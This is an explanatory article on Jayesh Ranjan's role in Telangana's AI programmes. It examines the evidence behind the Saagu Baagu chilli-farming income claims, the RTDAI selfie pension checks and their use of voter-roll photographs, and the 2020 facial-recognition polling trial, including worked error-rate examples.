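# Jayesh Ranjan and the use of AI in Telangana's public services and agriculture

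## Jayesh Ranjan's role and Telangana's plans for AI in government

Jayesh Ranjan is a member of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the career corps whose officers run government departments across India. For about ten years, until April 2025, he headed the information technology department of Telangana, a southern state of between 35 and 40 million people with its capital at Hyderabad. In those years the state brought AI into several public services. Saagu Baagu, a project begun with the World Economic Forum, gave chilli farmers AI-based advice. Software called RTDAI used selfies to confirm that pensioners were alive. Election staff used facial recognition to check voters at ten polling stations in 2020. The state also used a system named Samagra Vedika, which combined records from many government databases, to decide who qualified for welfare. The harm from a mistake varies greatly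 between these uses, since poor advice may lose a farmer part of a crop, while an error about identity or income can cut off a household's only support.

### Career

Ranjan entered the IAS in 1992 and ranked first in that year's intake, according to the World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Jayesh Ranjan*. He has degrees in psychology, business and public management. Before the IT job, he spent more than 12 years in rural postings, working on tribal development, natural resources and poverty relief. He also held posts in urban development, tourism and industrial promotion.

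Telangana separated from Andhra Pradesh in June 2014, and Ranjan became its IT secretary when the state was formed, according to Suares (2025) in *I am neither from Telangana, nor politically aligned; I deliver work*. He also ran the Industries and Commerce department, and he kept both posts when the Congress party replaced the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS) in government at the end of 2023. Ranjan said he lasted under rival parties because he comes from Lucknow, in the north, and has no political family or local caste ties.

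The government moved Ranjan out of IT and industries in April 2025, according to The News Minute's *Jayesh Ranjan made head of HMDA metro area*. He went to the Chief Minister's Office to lead a new Industry and Investment Cell and SPEED (Smart Proactive Efficient and Effective Delivery), a unit for pushing large projects through. In December 2025 he took charge of urban development for the Hyderabad metropolitan area, and SPEED stayed with the Chief Secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ranjan named head of HMDA metro area*. Sanjay Jaju, who became Chief Secretary in June 2026, took over SPEED and the IT department together.

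On October 28, 2026, the government transferred Ranjan again, this time to the Environment, Forests, Science and Technology department (Srinivas, 2026, *IAS Officers Including Jayesh Ranjan Transferred*). A day earlier, he had confirmed that he was seeking voluntary retirement nearly 11 months early (*Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan*, agency report on Prokerala, 2026). So he no longer has charge of any of the AI systems, and he may soon leave government.

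### What a secretary decides

In an Indian state, the elected minister sets a department's policy and answers for it in the legislature. The secretary is the department's administrative head. He advises the minister, directs the staff, signs orders and agreements, and strongly influences which proposals advance and how fast. He does not make law, and large spending needs approval from the finance department or the cabinet. Ranjan's titles, "Principal Secretary" and "Special Chief Secretary", are ranks of this office.

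The launch of the state's AI programme shows the division fairly well. The minister, K.T. Rama Rao, declared 2020 the "Year of AI". Ranjan had announced the plan to companies months earlier, and on launch day he signed the agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad (IIT Hyderabad's *IIT-Hyderabad signs MoU with Telangana Govt*). Others carried out much of the work. Ranjan said in December 2019 that Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, would implement the programme (Business Standard's *Telangana to declare 2020 as "Year of AI" on January 2*). Rama Devi Lanka, a director in his department, ran the projects day to day.

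Telangana State Technology Services (TSTS), the state-owned company that supplied the face-matching app, is another separate actor. It builds and buys technology for departments and has an interest in selling the results. In an account on NITI for States, a portal of the central government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, a Telangana official says a consultancy wing under TSTS will take the state's in-house technology to other states.

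Other bodies use the systems once they exist. Ranjan's department could offer face matching for elections, but the State Election Commission, which is constitutionally independent of the government, decides how local polls run. Pension and welfare authorities decide what happens to people the software rejects. For Saagu Baagu, the department depended on the World Economic Forum, the state agricultural university and outside firms. Ranjan therefore did not design every system or make every decision that led to an error. He had most influence over which ideas became pilots and which suppliers got a chance, and he was the official who most often defended the programme in public.

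His two departments also had conflicting aims. The World Economic Forum's biography describes his task as finding uses for IT in government, attracting investment and promoting "digital empowerment". He wanted technology firms to settle and grow in Hyderabad, and he also brought their products into public services. This made pilots easy to start but gave him less reason to look hard for those that should be stopped.

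### The Year of AI

Ranjan announced the Year of AI in September 2019. He told companies that government agencies would set problems and release datasets for them to run their algorithms on, and the state had also signed up with NITI Aayog to run pilots (Business Standard's *2020- "Year of AI" for Telangana* (2019)). He later explained in INDIAai's *AI led adoptions Telangana leads the way* that the state chose a full year because it wanted to sustain attention for longer than a few events could.

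Counts of the events vary. *How is Telangana shaping Digital Transformation through Emerging Technologies?* (Lanka, 2021) gives a calendar of 74 events with 12 partner organisations. Ranjan said that more than 60 planned programmes were carried out in a year disrupted by the pandemic (Telangana Today, *AI adoption major focus for Telangana*, 2021). Invest Telangana, the state's investment site, lists more than 120 events. The largest figure may include events that partners added later. These are counts of hackathons, meetings and courses, so they do not show whether any service improved.

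The more lasting product was *Telangana's AI Framework* (2020), a policy document that the Government of Telangana published that June. Its six parts cover shared data and computing power, skills, ethics and privacy, research, adoption, and an investment fund. The main target was for AI to contribute $5 billion to the state's IT exports by 2025. Rama Rao, the minister, wrote in the preface that he expected AI systems to guide "all major policy decisions" on the economy, food, security and health, which is a much broader claim than any Ranjan is on record as making in this period.

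The framework only lists intentions for safeguards. An ethics group led by academics would write guidelines for each sector. Purchasing rules might encourage "explainable" AI, meaning systems whose reasons a person can inspect. Agencies would train their staff to understand a system's limits and to know where a human must review a decision that has legal effects for someone. For pensions and welfare, the last of these safeguards matters most. The state ran at least one sensitive pilot, which tried face matching on voters in January 2020, five months before it published the framework.

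### The Emerging Technologies Wing and open data

Within the IT department, the Emerging Technologies Wing did most of the work on AI. Lanka traces the wing to the state's 2016 technology policy and says it had two aims: to help an industry grow and to get government to adopt that industry's products. The wing identified a use for a technology, then set up a project with a department and outside partners. In November 2021 Lanka counted more than 35 active projects, at least 15 of them in AI and the rest in blockchain, drones and connected sensors. The portfolio included Saagu Baagu, RTDAI, face recognition for voting, cotton-pest detection, traffic lights and a tool to spot people without face masks.

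The wing relied partly on an open data policy for its data. The policy, also from 2016, obliges government bodies to share data with the public. By June 2020 the state's portal held 192 datasets, including timetables for Hyderabad's metro and suburban trains. Ranjan said in 2020 that Telangana was the second Indian state to adopt such a policy, after Sikkim.

Open data of this kind covers weather, prices and buses. The open data policy does not address who may combine personal records, such as a pensioner's photograph or a family's property records. The Government of Telangana's *AI-Powered Telangana* (2024), a strategy issued while Ranjan was still secretary, brings open and personal data closer together by grading departments' datasets on one three-level scale. Records at the lowest level are not yet digital, and those at the middle level are digital and standardised but aggregated. Records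 at the top level, which are the most valuable to AI developers, are digital at the level of the individual citizen and comply with national data protection law.

### Ranjan's case for using AI

Ranjan made his argument most directly in November 2020, when he told an online conference on data science and the UN's development goals that AI should serve social innovation and that "modern farmers have to be digital farmers". Telangana Today's *TS govt to use AI for agricultural innovation* (2020) reports that the state had created datasets on weather, farm prices and the location of market yards, and that the agricultural university was building a data hub with partners. The idea seems to be that if the government makes good data accessible, innovators and farmers will do the rest.

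A dataset on a portal doesn't help smallholders until someone turns it into advice and delivers it in Telugu, in the right week of the season. This last step is the weak point, and Ranjan's own department knew it. Lanka's slides list the high cost of delivering services to farmers as one of the main obstacles to agricultural innovation. By May 2021 Ranjan could point to about 80 technical solutions for farming from start-ups and other innovators, but they were still some way from use on farms. The state had passed them to the agricultural university for research.

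In 2024 he shifted his emphasis from data to procurement. He told a national AI summit that many governments are serious about AI but do not know how to buy it. He said Telangana had found a way, citing the 52 uses of AI it had rolled out in four years. Gupta (2024), in *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases*, quotes him offering start-ups a first work order from the state with "no bids or competition". A young company with no customers cannot win a normal tender because it lacks the required track record, and a state order helps it build one.

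Whether a direct work order is wise depends on the product. For an app that recognises poachers in wildlife photographs, which Telangana had on trial in a couple of reserves, a weak supplier wastes some money. For a system that verifies people's identities, competition also lets the government run rival products on the same test and compare their errors. A direct work order omits this step unless somebody arranges a test separately.

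Four steps in the 2024 strategy partly address the worry. A department first names a problem. It then looks for early prototypes from companies and universities and tests them in controlled conditions. Next it runs a pilot with real users to measure how well the solution works. Only solutions that prove effective are expanded statewide, through a competitive request for proposals, so only the trial would take place without bidding. The sequence is sensible, but its description sets no figure that a pilot must reach, which makes it hard for a pilot to fail, and names nobody outside the department to judge the result.

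Ranjan's favourite example that year was Mitra, an app for parents and teachers who suspect that a young person uses drugs. They fill in a 39-point survey, and an algorithm estimates the probability that the person will become an addict and suggests what to do. Ranjan called the first results very encouraging. Judging them would require knowing how many young people Mitra wrongly marked as high-risk and how many at-risk young people it missed, but he gave neither number.

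His later remarks on SPEED show the same temperament. He told Suares that files stall because they sit with one officer after another for months, and that the solution is to have fewer layers and put one person in charge. He had prepared the plan for a skills university in 11 days after the education department had spent six months on it without result. He was talking about roads and buildings rather than software, but it is a fair guess that he ran AI pilots on similar instincts. Some of the layers that slow a file are also where a lawyer or an auditor would object.

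### How face matching works, and how it fails

Two of the Telangana systems depend on comparing faces. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score, such as 0.81, for how similar two lists are. The score doesn't establish that two photographs show the same person, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the system counts them as a match.

The system can therefore make two kinds of error. In a false rejection, it fails to recognise a person who is who they say they are, perhaps because the stored photograph is 20 years old or the light is poor. In a false acceptance, it mistakes one person for another. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A better algorithm can reduce both, but with any given algorithm the operator has to choose a balance between them. A single "accuracy" figure does not show that balance.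 If 100,000 genuine pensioners use a system with a false rejection rate of 2%, it is "98% accurate" for them but wrongly turns away 2,000.

It also matters how many faces the system compares. In one-to-one matching (verification), a person first claims an identity and the software checks the new picture against the one photograph on file. RTDAI works like this: the pensioner enters a pension number, and the system fetches the matching photograph. In one-to-many matching (identification), the software searches for a face among many, as police do with a picture of an unknown suspect. The second task is much harder. If the chance of a false acceptance in a single comparison is $f$, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ strangers is

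$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is 1 in 10,000, a one-to-one check wrongly accepts 0.01% of impostors. A search through 1,000 strangers produces at least one false match about 9.5% of the time, and a search through a million produces about 100. Objections to police face searches therefore do not apply unchanged to a pension check, and a good result on a pension check is no evidence that a search would be safe. For pensions, false rejection is usually the bigger worry, because nearly all applicants are genuine.

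### The law on personal data

For most of Ranjan's time as secretary, India had a constitutional right to privacy but no general statute setting out its details. In August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The state may still limit that right, but the leading opinion requires a law that authorises the intrusion, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Stopping pension fraud would qualify as a legitimate aim without much difficulty. The requirement of a law is harder to meet for a pilot based on a department's order or a policy framework, because neither is an act of the legislature.

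Rules from 2011 treated biometric data as sensitive, but they applied only to companies, not government departments, so Telangana's 2020 framework refers to a future national privacy law. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the central government waited more than two years to start bringing it into force.

In November 2025 it set a three-stage timetable. The definitions and the provisions for a Data Protection Board took effect at once. Registration of "consent managers", firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, was to start after a year. The main duties on notice, consent and security, and people's rights to correct and erase their data, were to start after 18 months, in May 2027. On that timetable, a pensioner whom a face check wrongly rejects in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the Act's right to correction. Even when the main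 provisions apply, the Act will let government bodies process personal data for benefits and services without fresh consent in some circumstances, such as when the data are already in a government database that the central government has notified for the purpose.

One provision that did take effect in November 2025 makes outside scrutiny harder. It widened the exemption for personal information in the Right to Information Act, which obliges public bodies to answer citizens' requests for records. Officials may still release such information where the public interest outweighs the harm, but the exemption no longer contains its own public-interest test.

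## Saagu Baagu: AI services for chilli farmers

The Saagu Baagu ("agricultural advancement") pilot ran from May 2022 to March 2023 in Khammam district, in eastern Telangana. It offered chilli growers soil tests that took minutes, farming advice on WhatsApp, machine grading of their harvest and a way to sell it online. Its backers have claimed for nearly three years that it doubled farmers' incomes, but the published evidence is limited.

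### The partners

Saagu Baagu grew out of Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation (AI4AI), an initiative that the World Economic Forum's technology centre in India launched with the Telangana government in August 2020. More than 60 partners joined weekly workshops that ran until March 2021. The partners collected possible farm uses of AI, drones and sensors and ranked them by practicality and likely effect. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation* (2021) lists smarter pesticide use, crop insurance based on remote sensing, and machines that measure the quality of produce among the ideas they favoured.

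The state's Department of Agriculture led the project that followed, with support from Ranjan's IT department. The state agricultural university supplied knowledge of the crop. The Forum's centre designed the scheme and brought the parties together. The Gates Foundation paid Digital Green, a non-profit that spreads farming advice through video and phones, to run it. Digital Green led three companies: KrishiTantra for soil tests, AgNext for grading and Kalgudi for online sales. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023), the main account of the pilot, describes this division of work. Its listed contributors are staff of the Forum and Digital Green, so the organisations that designed and ran the project also reported on it.

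The Forum reasoned that start-ups lose money if they have to find and teach smallholders one at a time. The average Telangana farmer works 2.77 acres. A government already has field workers, farmer groups and data, and it can lend them to companies at little cost. Chilli was a sensible crop to try this with because growers have a lot at stake. Hybrid seed and labour are expensive, pests are common and prices swing widely.

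### From soil test to sale

KrishiTantra's test measured 12 soil properties and gave results in 20 minutes. Farmers had previously waited 20 to 25 days for laboratory results, by which time they might have bought the season's fertiliser. The company's founder said that farmers in a sister project called EMircha, which covered both Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, received the test report and fertiliser recommendations within 24 hours.

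While the crop grew, farmers got advice through a WhatsApp chatbot that Digital Green built with a software firm, ColouredCow. They entered the age of the crop, and the bot sent messages suited to that stage, at 6 p.m. for chilli. They could also choose a crop and a stage and read the advice at any time. The bot asked whether they were willing to follow the advice and requested photographs of their fields. The Forum calls the bot "AI-enabled" but doesn't explain what the AI adds, and most of the functions it describes would work with a menu and a timed list of messages.

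To get farmers to use Saagu Baagu, Digital Green and the state trained local "community resource persons", who enrolled growers and showed videos at village meetings. M. Venkata Narayana, who farms three acres with his family, saw a video on transplanting chilli at one of these meetings. He attended more meetings before signing up for the WhatsApp messages.

Traders usually judge chillies by eye at harvest, so farmers have little evidence to bargain with. AgNext put machines in market yards to analyse samples and issue quality certificates. An objective grade helps farmers with good chillies but may not help those with a poor crop. Digital Green's *National Workshop on Digital Innovations for Chilli Farmers* (2023) records a farmers' representative from Andhra Pradesh telling the workshop that 600 members of his group had tested their produce and 180 had received an A grade.

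Kalgudi then offered the crop to buyers online, which could spare the farmer a market commission and a trip to the yard. It also received soil-test reports early in the season so it could start lining up buyers before the harvest. The partners exchanged this information through Farmstack, Digital Green's data-sharing software. According to Digital Green Trust's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023), the partners collected and shared data on more than 6,200 farmers, with the farmers' consent. The data comprised nearly 15 datasets, including land records, personal details and credit assessments. The trust adds that most farmers in its wider chilli programme understood why it collected their data.

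### What the pilot counted

The Forum's June 2023 report credits the project with an impact on more than 17,000 farmers "through advisory, quality testing and market connect", which suggests that far more people used the grading and sales services than did. About 7,000 farmers enrolled in the project. By March 2023, 17,408 farmers, some of them outside the project, had attended sessions on pests and disease or received advice from the chatbot, though elsewhere the report gives the number receiving advice as nearly 15,000. Only 3,976 farmers had received quality certificates, from three machines. Digital Green had listed 5,000 farmers on Kalgudi's platform, but those farmers had not necessarily sold anything there.

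The strongest result was that farmers who sold through the project in the first period of trading earned Rs 1,870 (about $23) more per 100 kg than through traditional channels. They saved on commissions, transport and packaging, and the Forum also credits clearer pricing. It doesn't say how many farmers sold this way or how much they sold by weight. Farmers with better chillies may also have been more willing to try a channel that graded the crop, so part of the difference may reflect the quality of their chillies.

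EMircha produced a lower figure of Rs 1,250 per 100 kg and a 16.4% saving on inputs such as fertiliser. The 16.4% estimate came from a study by Kalgudi, a project partner that had an interest in a good result.

The Forum's table of indicators for Saagu Baagu lists yield, cultivation cost and household income, but the report gives no measured results for them and describes no comparison group. In June 2023, the public evidence therefore showed that farmers had used the services and that some had sold on better terms.

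### The claim that incomes doubled

Much larger claims appeared around January 2024. The World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* credits the pilot with 21% higher yields per acre, 9% less pesticide, 5% less fertiliser and 8% higher prices. It says incomes rose by more than Rs 66,000 (about $800) an acre each crop cycle, "effectively doubling" earnings. The page names no survey and gives no sample size.

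The nearest earlier source, Digital Green Trust's annual report from November 2023, mentions "an evaluation in Telangana" that found increases of 234 kg of chilli and Rs 61,391 in net income per acre. Spending per acre fell by Rs 2,666 on pesticides and Rs 307 on fertilisers. These numbers are close enough to the Forum's to suggest a common origin, but the trust doesn't name the evaluator or say what the farmers' results were compared with.

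If the 234 kg gain is the same as the 21% gain, the starting yield was about 1,110 kg an acre, well below the state average of about 1,560 kg in 2019-20. A bad year may explain the low starting yield. An Andhra Pradesh horticulture official told the February 2023 workshop that untimely rain in the previous year had cut chilli yields by 25% and tripled farmers' spending. A yield that falls by 25% and then fully recovers rises by 33%, even if farmers don't use the AI services. The evaluators may have allowed for this, usually done with a control group of similar farmers who went without the services in the same season.

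A rough calculation shows what the income claim requires. The Forum's state averages are 328,000 tonnes of chilli from 210,000 acres, or about 15.6 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kg). If a farmer sold all of that through the project, the premium would be worth

$$15.6 \times 1{,}870 \approx \text{Rs } 29{,}000 \text{ an acre}$$

This leaves about Rs 37,000 of the claimed Rs 66,000 unexplained. By the trust's figures, savings on pesticide and fertiliser would account for roughly Rs 3,000, and the remaining Rs 34,000 would have to come from the larger harvest. A 21% increase on 15.6 quintals is about 3.3 quintals, so each extra quintal would have to bring in about Rs 10,300 after picking and drying costs.

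The claim is possible, but only if several conditions hold at once. The premium applies only to chillies sold through the project, so a farmer who sold half the crop that way would gain about Rs 14,600 from it. A gain of Rs 66,000 an acre also doubles earnings only if the farmer previously cleared about that much, and the Forum gives no starting income.

The figures changed as others repeated them. Krishi Jagran's *Saagu Baagu Project* misreported the 21% rise in yield as a 21% rise in "plant growth per acre". In late 2025 NITI Aayog called the results "promising and replicable". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Niti Aayog Lauds Telangana’s AI Booster for Agriculture*, it reported that prices rose 11% and "input use" fell 9%, but the Forum had reported the 9% for pesticide alone. A report by the consultancy BCG and the investor Prosus repeated the broader wording about inputs in 2026, according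 to The Siasat Daily's *AI on farms shows how Telangana can bridge access gaps*. None of these accounts describes a new measurement, so the endorsements add little to the original evidence.

No evaluation of Saagu Baagu with a control group appears to be public, but there is better evidence on similar services. IDinsight's *Supporting Digital Green bringing tech enabled solutions to agricultural extension* reviewed research on Digital Green's older video method, including four rigorous randomised trials. The studies generally found that farmers learned more and adopted more of the recommended practices, but results for production and yield were mixed. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports on a study that randomly varied when 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, in eastern India, got access to digital advice. Access raised yields modestly and made farmers much less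 likely to lose their crop.

Rice is a different crop, and the Odisha service didn't include grading or sales. Still, these studies make it plausible that Saagu Baagu helped some farmers, though they also make a 21% rise in yield within one season look high. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank figure that small farmers in the state saved up to $560 by using AI weather forecasts, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of the chilli project.

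### Obstacles in the villages and markets

The Forum's report is more useful on the obstacles the project faced. Many farmers buy seed and pesticide on credit from a nearby dealer and sell to a local trader who pays cash at once. A better price online doesn't help them much if they need the money that day. To change how they buy and sell, they would need affordable credit, which none of the four services provided.

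Certificates had a similar problem, because they raise prices only if buyers trust them. AgNext held orientation sessions for 35 traders between January and March 2023, near the end of the pilot.

The third obstacle was the lack of independent checks on the tools. In *How to make digital transformation of agriculture work. Lessons from Telangana*, Gim Huay Neo, a managing director at the Forum, and K.T. Rama Rao, the minister who launched the Year of AI, called advice the riskiest farm service because a wrong recommendation can cost a farmer income. They acknowledged that conventional farm advice goes through a structured system of validation, while no independent institution validates advice from AI and other new tools. The agricultural university lent the project its expertise, but this was not an independent test. By the time Neo and Rao wrote, the pilot had sent its advice to thousands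 of growers.

### Half a million farmers

The state's targets grew much faster than its published counts. In August 2021 it aimed to reach at least 100,000 farmers over four crop cycles. By July 2023 it planned to serve 20,000 chilli and groundnut farmers in three districts first and 100,000 farmers by 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Saagu Baagu* (2023). That October the government raised the target to 500,000 farmers across ten districts and five crops.

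The Government of Telangana's *Request for Expression of Interest For ‘Saagu Baagu’ Project 2.0* (2023) offered companies no money. It invited them to sign non-binding agreements, find their own funds and accept full liability for their work. The state would provide data, field support and introductions to farmer groups, which might pay fees on their members' behalf. In the pilot, the Gates Foundation had paid for the work on the ground. A lead start-up also needed experience of a project that had reached at least 10,000 farmers, directly or indirectly, more than Saagu Baagu had enrolled.

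The terms for measuring results were also weak. Each company would record its own baseline, monitor its own progress and plan its own evaluation, with officials reviewing the data. The document does not require a control group. A company that had to attract farmers and funders would therefore have been largely assessing its own results, much as the pilot's partners had.

The government expected to sign the first partnerships by January 2024. A new government took office in December 2023, and in February 2024 the state was still scheduling a technical session for interested organisations. There is little sign of growth after that. Deccan Chronicle's account of the NITI Aayog report still said just over 7,000 farmers had benefited, and in August 2026 a World Economic Forum page still described reaching 500,000 farmers "by 2025" as a plan. Later enrolments may have gone unpublished.

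The Agriculture Data Exchange (ADeX), which the state built with the Forum and the Indian Institute of Science, opened in 2023. A start-up or researcher signs an agreement and requests a dataset through the platform, and the body that supplied the data decides whether to release it (Dwivedi, 2023, *Telangana Govt to Soon Launch Agriculture Data Exchange to Boost Research*). The first datasets held no personal information. The Forum describes the exchange as live but doesn't report how many users it has or how many farm services have been built on it, so its value to farmers is unknown.

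The sandbox was meant to let companies try new tools under controlled conditions on the agricultural university's test farms, and to certify the ones that met agreed standards. This would have addressed Neo and Rao's worry about unchecked advice. In June 2023 the Forum expected the sandbox to open by the end of the year, and a few months later the state gave March 2024 as the date. It is unclear whether it ever opened.

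In November 2026 the state announced that another service, Bharat VISTAAR, would offer AI farm advice in Telugu, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy. It is also unclear whether this will use anything from Saagu Baagu.

### Ranjan's claims for farm technology

From the start, Ranjan publicly argued for farm technology as a way to raise farmers' incomes. In March 2021, he co-signed the preface to the Forum's AI4AI paper with several central government officials. They wrote that India could hope to double farmers' incomes only by bringing emerging technology into agriculture. At the launch of Saagu Baagu that August, he called adopting technology "the only sustainable approach" to improving farmers' lives, as quoted in Tech Observer's *Telangana picks global tech innovators to pump state agri sector*.

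This is too strong. The paper whose preface he had signed says it is also essential to invest in low-tech measures and new policies, and the pilot later showed how much a farmer's choice of where to buy and sell depends on credit.

His statements in 2023 were more varied. In May he said that new technology should improve ordinary people's daily lives and incomes, and that he wanted ideas from local entrepreneurs. The foreword he co-signed in June credits Saagu Baagu with an impact on the lives of more than 7,000 chilli farmers, but gives no figure for their income. The abstract of his November talk at ICTforAg 2023, a conference on digital agriculture, calls the doubling of farm incomes an "unfulfilled" national promise. It expresses confidence that technology could be the "game changer" that more than doubled them in Telangana, and adds that the state was already expanding the use of some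 tools that had tested well.

Ranjan raised the theme again in November 2025, when he was working in the Chief Minister's Office. He told a conference in Hyderabad that technology had the potential to double farmers' incomes and that growers of rice, maize and cotton could earn significantly more. His claim is about what technology could do, and he does not cite the 21% rise in yield or the extra Rs 66,000 an acre in any of these statements. Those figures come from the Forum and others who repeated them.

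To support this, he cited more than 80 technologies that the state had identified for these crops. He said they were on trial at agricultural university farms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Technology Can Help In Doubling Farmers’ Income* (2025). In May 2021 he had cited roughly 80 solutions that were then with the state's agricultural university for research. The two lists may differ, but four and a half years later he was still describing trials on university land.

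## Face matching for pensioners and for voters in 2020

Retired employees of the Telangana government must submit a life certificate once a year to prove they are still alive, or their pension stops. Until 2019 they usually had to get it at a treasury office, a bank or a MeeSeva centre, one of the state's counters for public services. Mishra, in *Telangana govt introduces app for pensioners to generate life certificate*, describes a retired official living in Hyderabad who had to travel about 100 km each year, which took a couple of days. RTDAI let him do it at home with a phone. Within a year the state was trying the same software on voters, a harder task.

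### The selfie life certificate

The pensioner opens T App Folio, the state's mobile app for public services, enters a name, a pension number and a voter ID number, and takes a selfie. A relative can also take the picture. RTDAI then makes three checks:

1. It compares the person's name, father's name and address with government records. Small differences in spelling don't matter if the other details agree. In an example from the IT department's slides, the pensioner's initial came before his name in one record and after it in the other, and the software accepted the match.
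2. It tests for liveness, meaning that it judges whether the camera has a living person in front of it or only a photograph. Otherwise a relative could hold up an old portrait.
3. It compares the selfie with a stored photograph.

The whole process takes just under a minute, according to a case study by IndiaAI, the central government's AI portal.

G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the state's commissioner for electronic services, told The Hindu that the service had a soft launch in April 2019, but The Reporters' Collective, an investigative outlet, dates the launch to November. Both may be right, because pensioners start filing their certificates in November. About 4,000 people had used the app before the first full filing season.

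In a March 2020 reply to a Right to Information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, TSTS put the accuracy for pensioners at 94% and reported no bugs. IndiaAI gives about 93% and suggests it could reach 96–98% as the system learns. At 94%, about 6,000 of every 100,000 users would have to try again, go to an office or give a fingerprint at a MeeSeva centre. That is a serious problem for anyone who cannot travel and a nuisance even when another method is nearby.

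### Choosing a threshold

Rizwan (2025), in *Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana's Facial Recognition System*, reports that the state's own documents include both successes and failures. Confident matches scored above 90% for similarity, and photographs of different people scored low. But the software failed to match some pairs of photographs of the same person, which scored only 34–50%.

An invented example shows what it could cost to accept such pairs. Suppose that four difficult genuine pairs score 35, 40, 45 and 50, and that four pairs of different people score 20, 30, 38 and 43. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them:

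| Threshold | Genuine pairs accepted | Pairs of different people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 44 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 39 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 34 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 51 to 44 adds no wrong matches in the example because it includes so few pairs of strangers. Among thousands of such pairs, some would probably score between 44 and 51. Accepting every genuine pair in the example means accepting two wrong ones. The state could have measured its error rates at each threshold using its pension records and a set of deliberately mismatched pairs.

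The most likely pension fraud is a family member who keeps collecting after the pensioner dies. That relative knows the pensioner's name and number and may look like them, so the check on names offers little protection. These are reasons for a strict face-matching threshold, but it is fair only if the people it turns away have an easy alternative.

### Photographs from the voter roll

RTDAI needed an older picture of each pensioner, and the state took it from the voter roll. The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, controls the roll and has a chief electoral officer to represent it in each state.

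In August 2025 Srinivas Kodali, a Hyderabad researcher who campaigns for digital privacy, complained to Telangana's chief electoral officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy, that the state had used voter ID photos for facial recognition. Sudarshan Reddy denied that his office had shared any such data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EPIC Database Used For Facial Recognition*. He then asked the state government for an explanation. On September 23 he told the Election Commission of India, in a letter published by The Reporters' Collective, that from March 2019 to July 2021 the pension service had used the names, voter ID numbers and photographs of 216,488 voters, and that nobody had told his office.

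His office had, however, approved and provided the connection through which the data flowed, so that MeeSeva centres could print voter cards. The state also had an older source, a programme that the Election Commission of India approved in 2015 to link voter records to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The matching ran on a state government database. The Supreme Court halted the programme that August, but the letter suggests that the commission never expressly told the state to destroy its copy. So the chief electoral officer can claim not to have known about the use of the photographs for pensions, but not about the state's access to them.

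The figure of 216,488 is also far larger than the number of pensioners who used the app in its first months, about 4,000. Use may have grown quickly after that, or the state may have drawn on the records of pensioners who never took a selfie, or counted voters from other services. By 2020 the state had extended face matching to driving licences and college admissions, and a state presentation from 2023 shows the admissions service relying on voter ID data too.

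It is harder to tell whether private firms saw the photographs. When Sudarshan Reddy asked the state this, its reply skipped the question. S.Q. Masood, a privacy activist, had obtained an invoice from Posidex Technologies, a Hyderabad software firm, through a Right to Information request. It shows that Posidex connected the pension service to the election department's voter data, and to Amazon's cloud service "to compare live photo with EPIC card photo". (EPIC is the official name of the voter ID card.)

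Two Posidex executives gave The Reporters' Collective conflicting answers. Venkat Reddy, the chief executive, said that as far as he knew the application did not use the Election Commission's data, and that his firm had supplied only a small component. Venkateshwar Rao, the managing director, who had earlier promoted the software for the state and run TSTS, said that the government chose the datasets and hosted the application, and that Posidex had no access to data. Rao's answer is compatible with the invoice, since a firm can build a connection without keeping the data that passes through it. Reddy's answer conflicts with both the invoice and the chief electoral officer's letter.

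Kodali argues that the Representation of the People Act, 1950 lets officials keep voter rolls only for electoral purposes. He asked for an independent inquiry and the deletion of all copies outside the chief electoral officer's office. He also told Rizwan that he would go to court if the Election Commission of India did nothing. The commission had not responded when the letter became public, and no inquiry or deletion order appears to have followed.

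### From pensions to polling stations

The IT department had wanted to use RTDAI on voters almost from the start. In 2019 it offered the software to the Election Commission of India to find duplicate names on the roll. A TSTS official later told the news agency PTI, in a report carried by The Week, that the commission did not respond. The Telangana State Election Commission, a separate body that runs local polls, was more willing to work with the department.

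Officials presented the voter project on January 2, 2020, at the launch of the Year of AI. The Hindu lists Ranjan among those present but does not quote him. His reported remarks in May 2021 on the state's AI work covered farming, training, computing facilities and data ethics, but not face matching. Venkateshwar Rao, election officials and unnamed staff argued publicly for both uses. Ranjan headed the department the whole time the pension service used voter photos, so he shares administrative responsibility for it. The public record does not show whether he knew where the photos came from.

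The trial took place on January 22, 2020, in Kompally, a municipality just north of Hyderabad. Allie (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology and Voter Turnout* that the state commission picked ten of the town's 36 polling stations at random. The commission said that people still voted under other people's names despite photo ID cards and party agents. It also worried that busy polling officers might fail to compare a voter's face with the picture on the roll, The News Minute reported in *Telangana govt to use of facial recognition to eliminate bogus voters*.

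At each of the ten stations, an extra officer checked the voter's identity document, took a photograph with a smartphone and sent it to a TSTS server. A green tick meant a match and a red one meant no match. The usual manual check also continued.

Officials' descriptions suggest that the app searched for each voter among many faces, although they called this verification. The Week's *India's first poll using face recognition app conducted peacefully in Telangana* (2020) explains that the app looked through a database and returned the voter's name and number. The official release carried by PTI describes a comparison with the photographs of all voters at the station, about 700 people. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match, an impostor who is not on the roll would match at least one of those voters about 6.8% of the time. If one in 1,000 does, the impostor would find a match about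 half the time.

A person on the station's roll who claimed to be a neighbour could get a green tick by matching their own photograph. The officer would notice only by comparing the name on the screen with the name the person had given.

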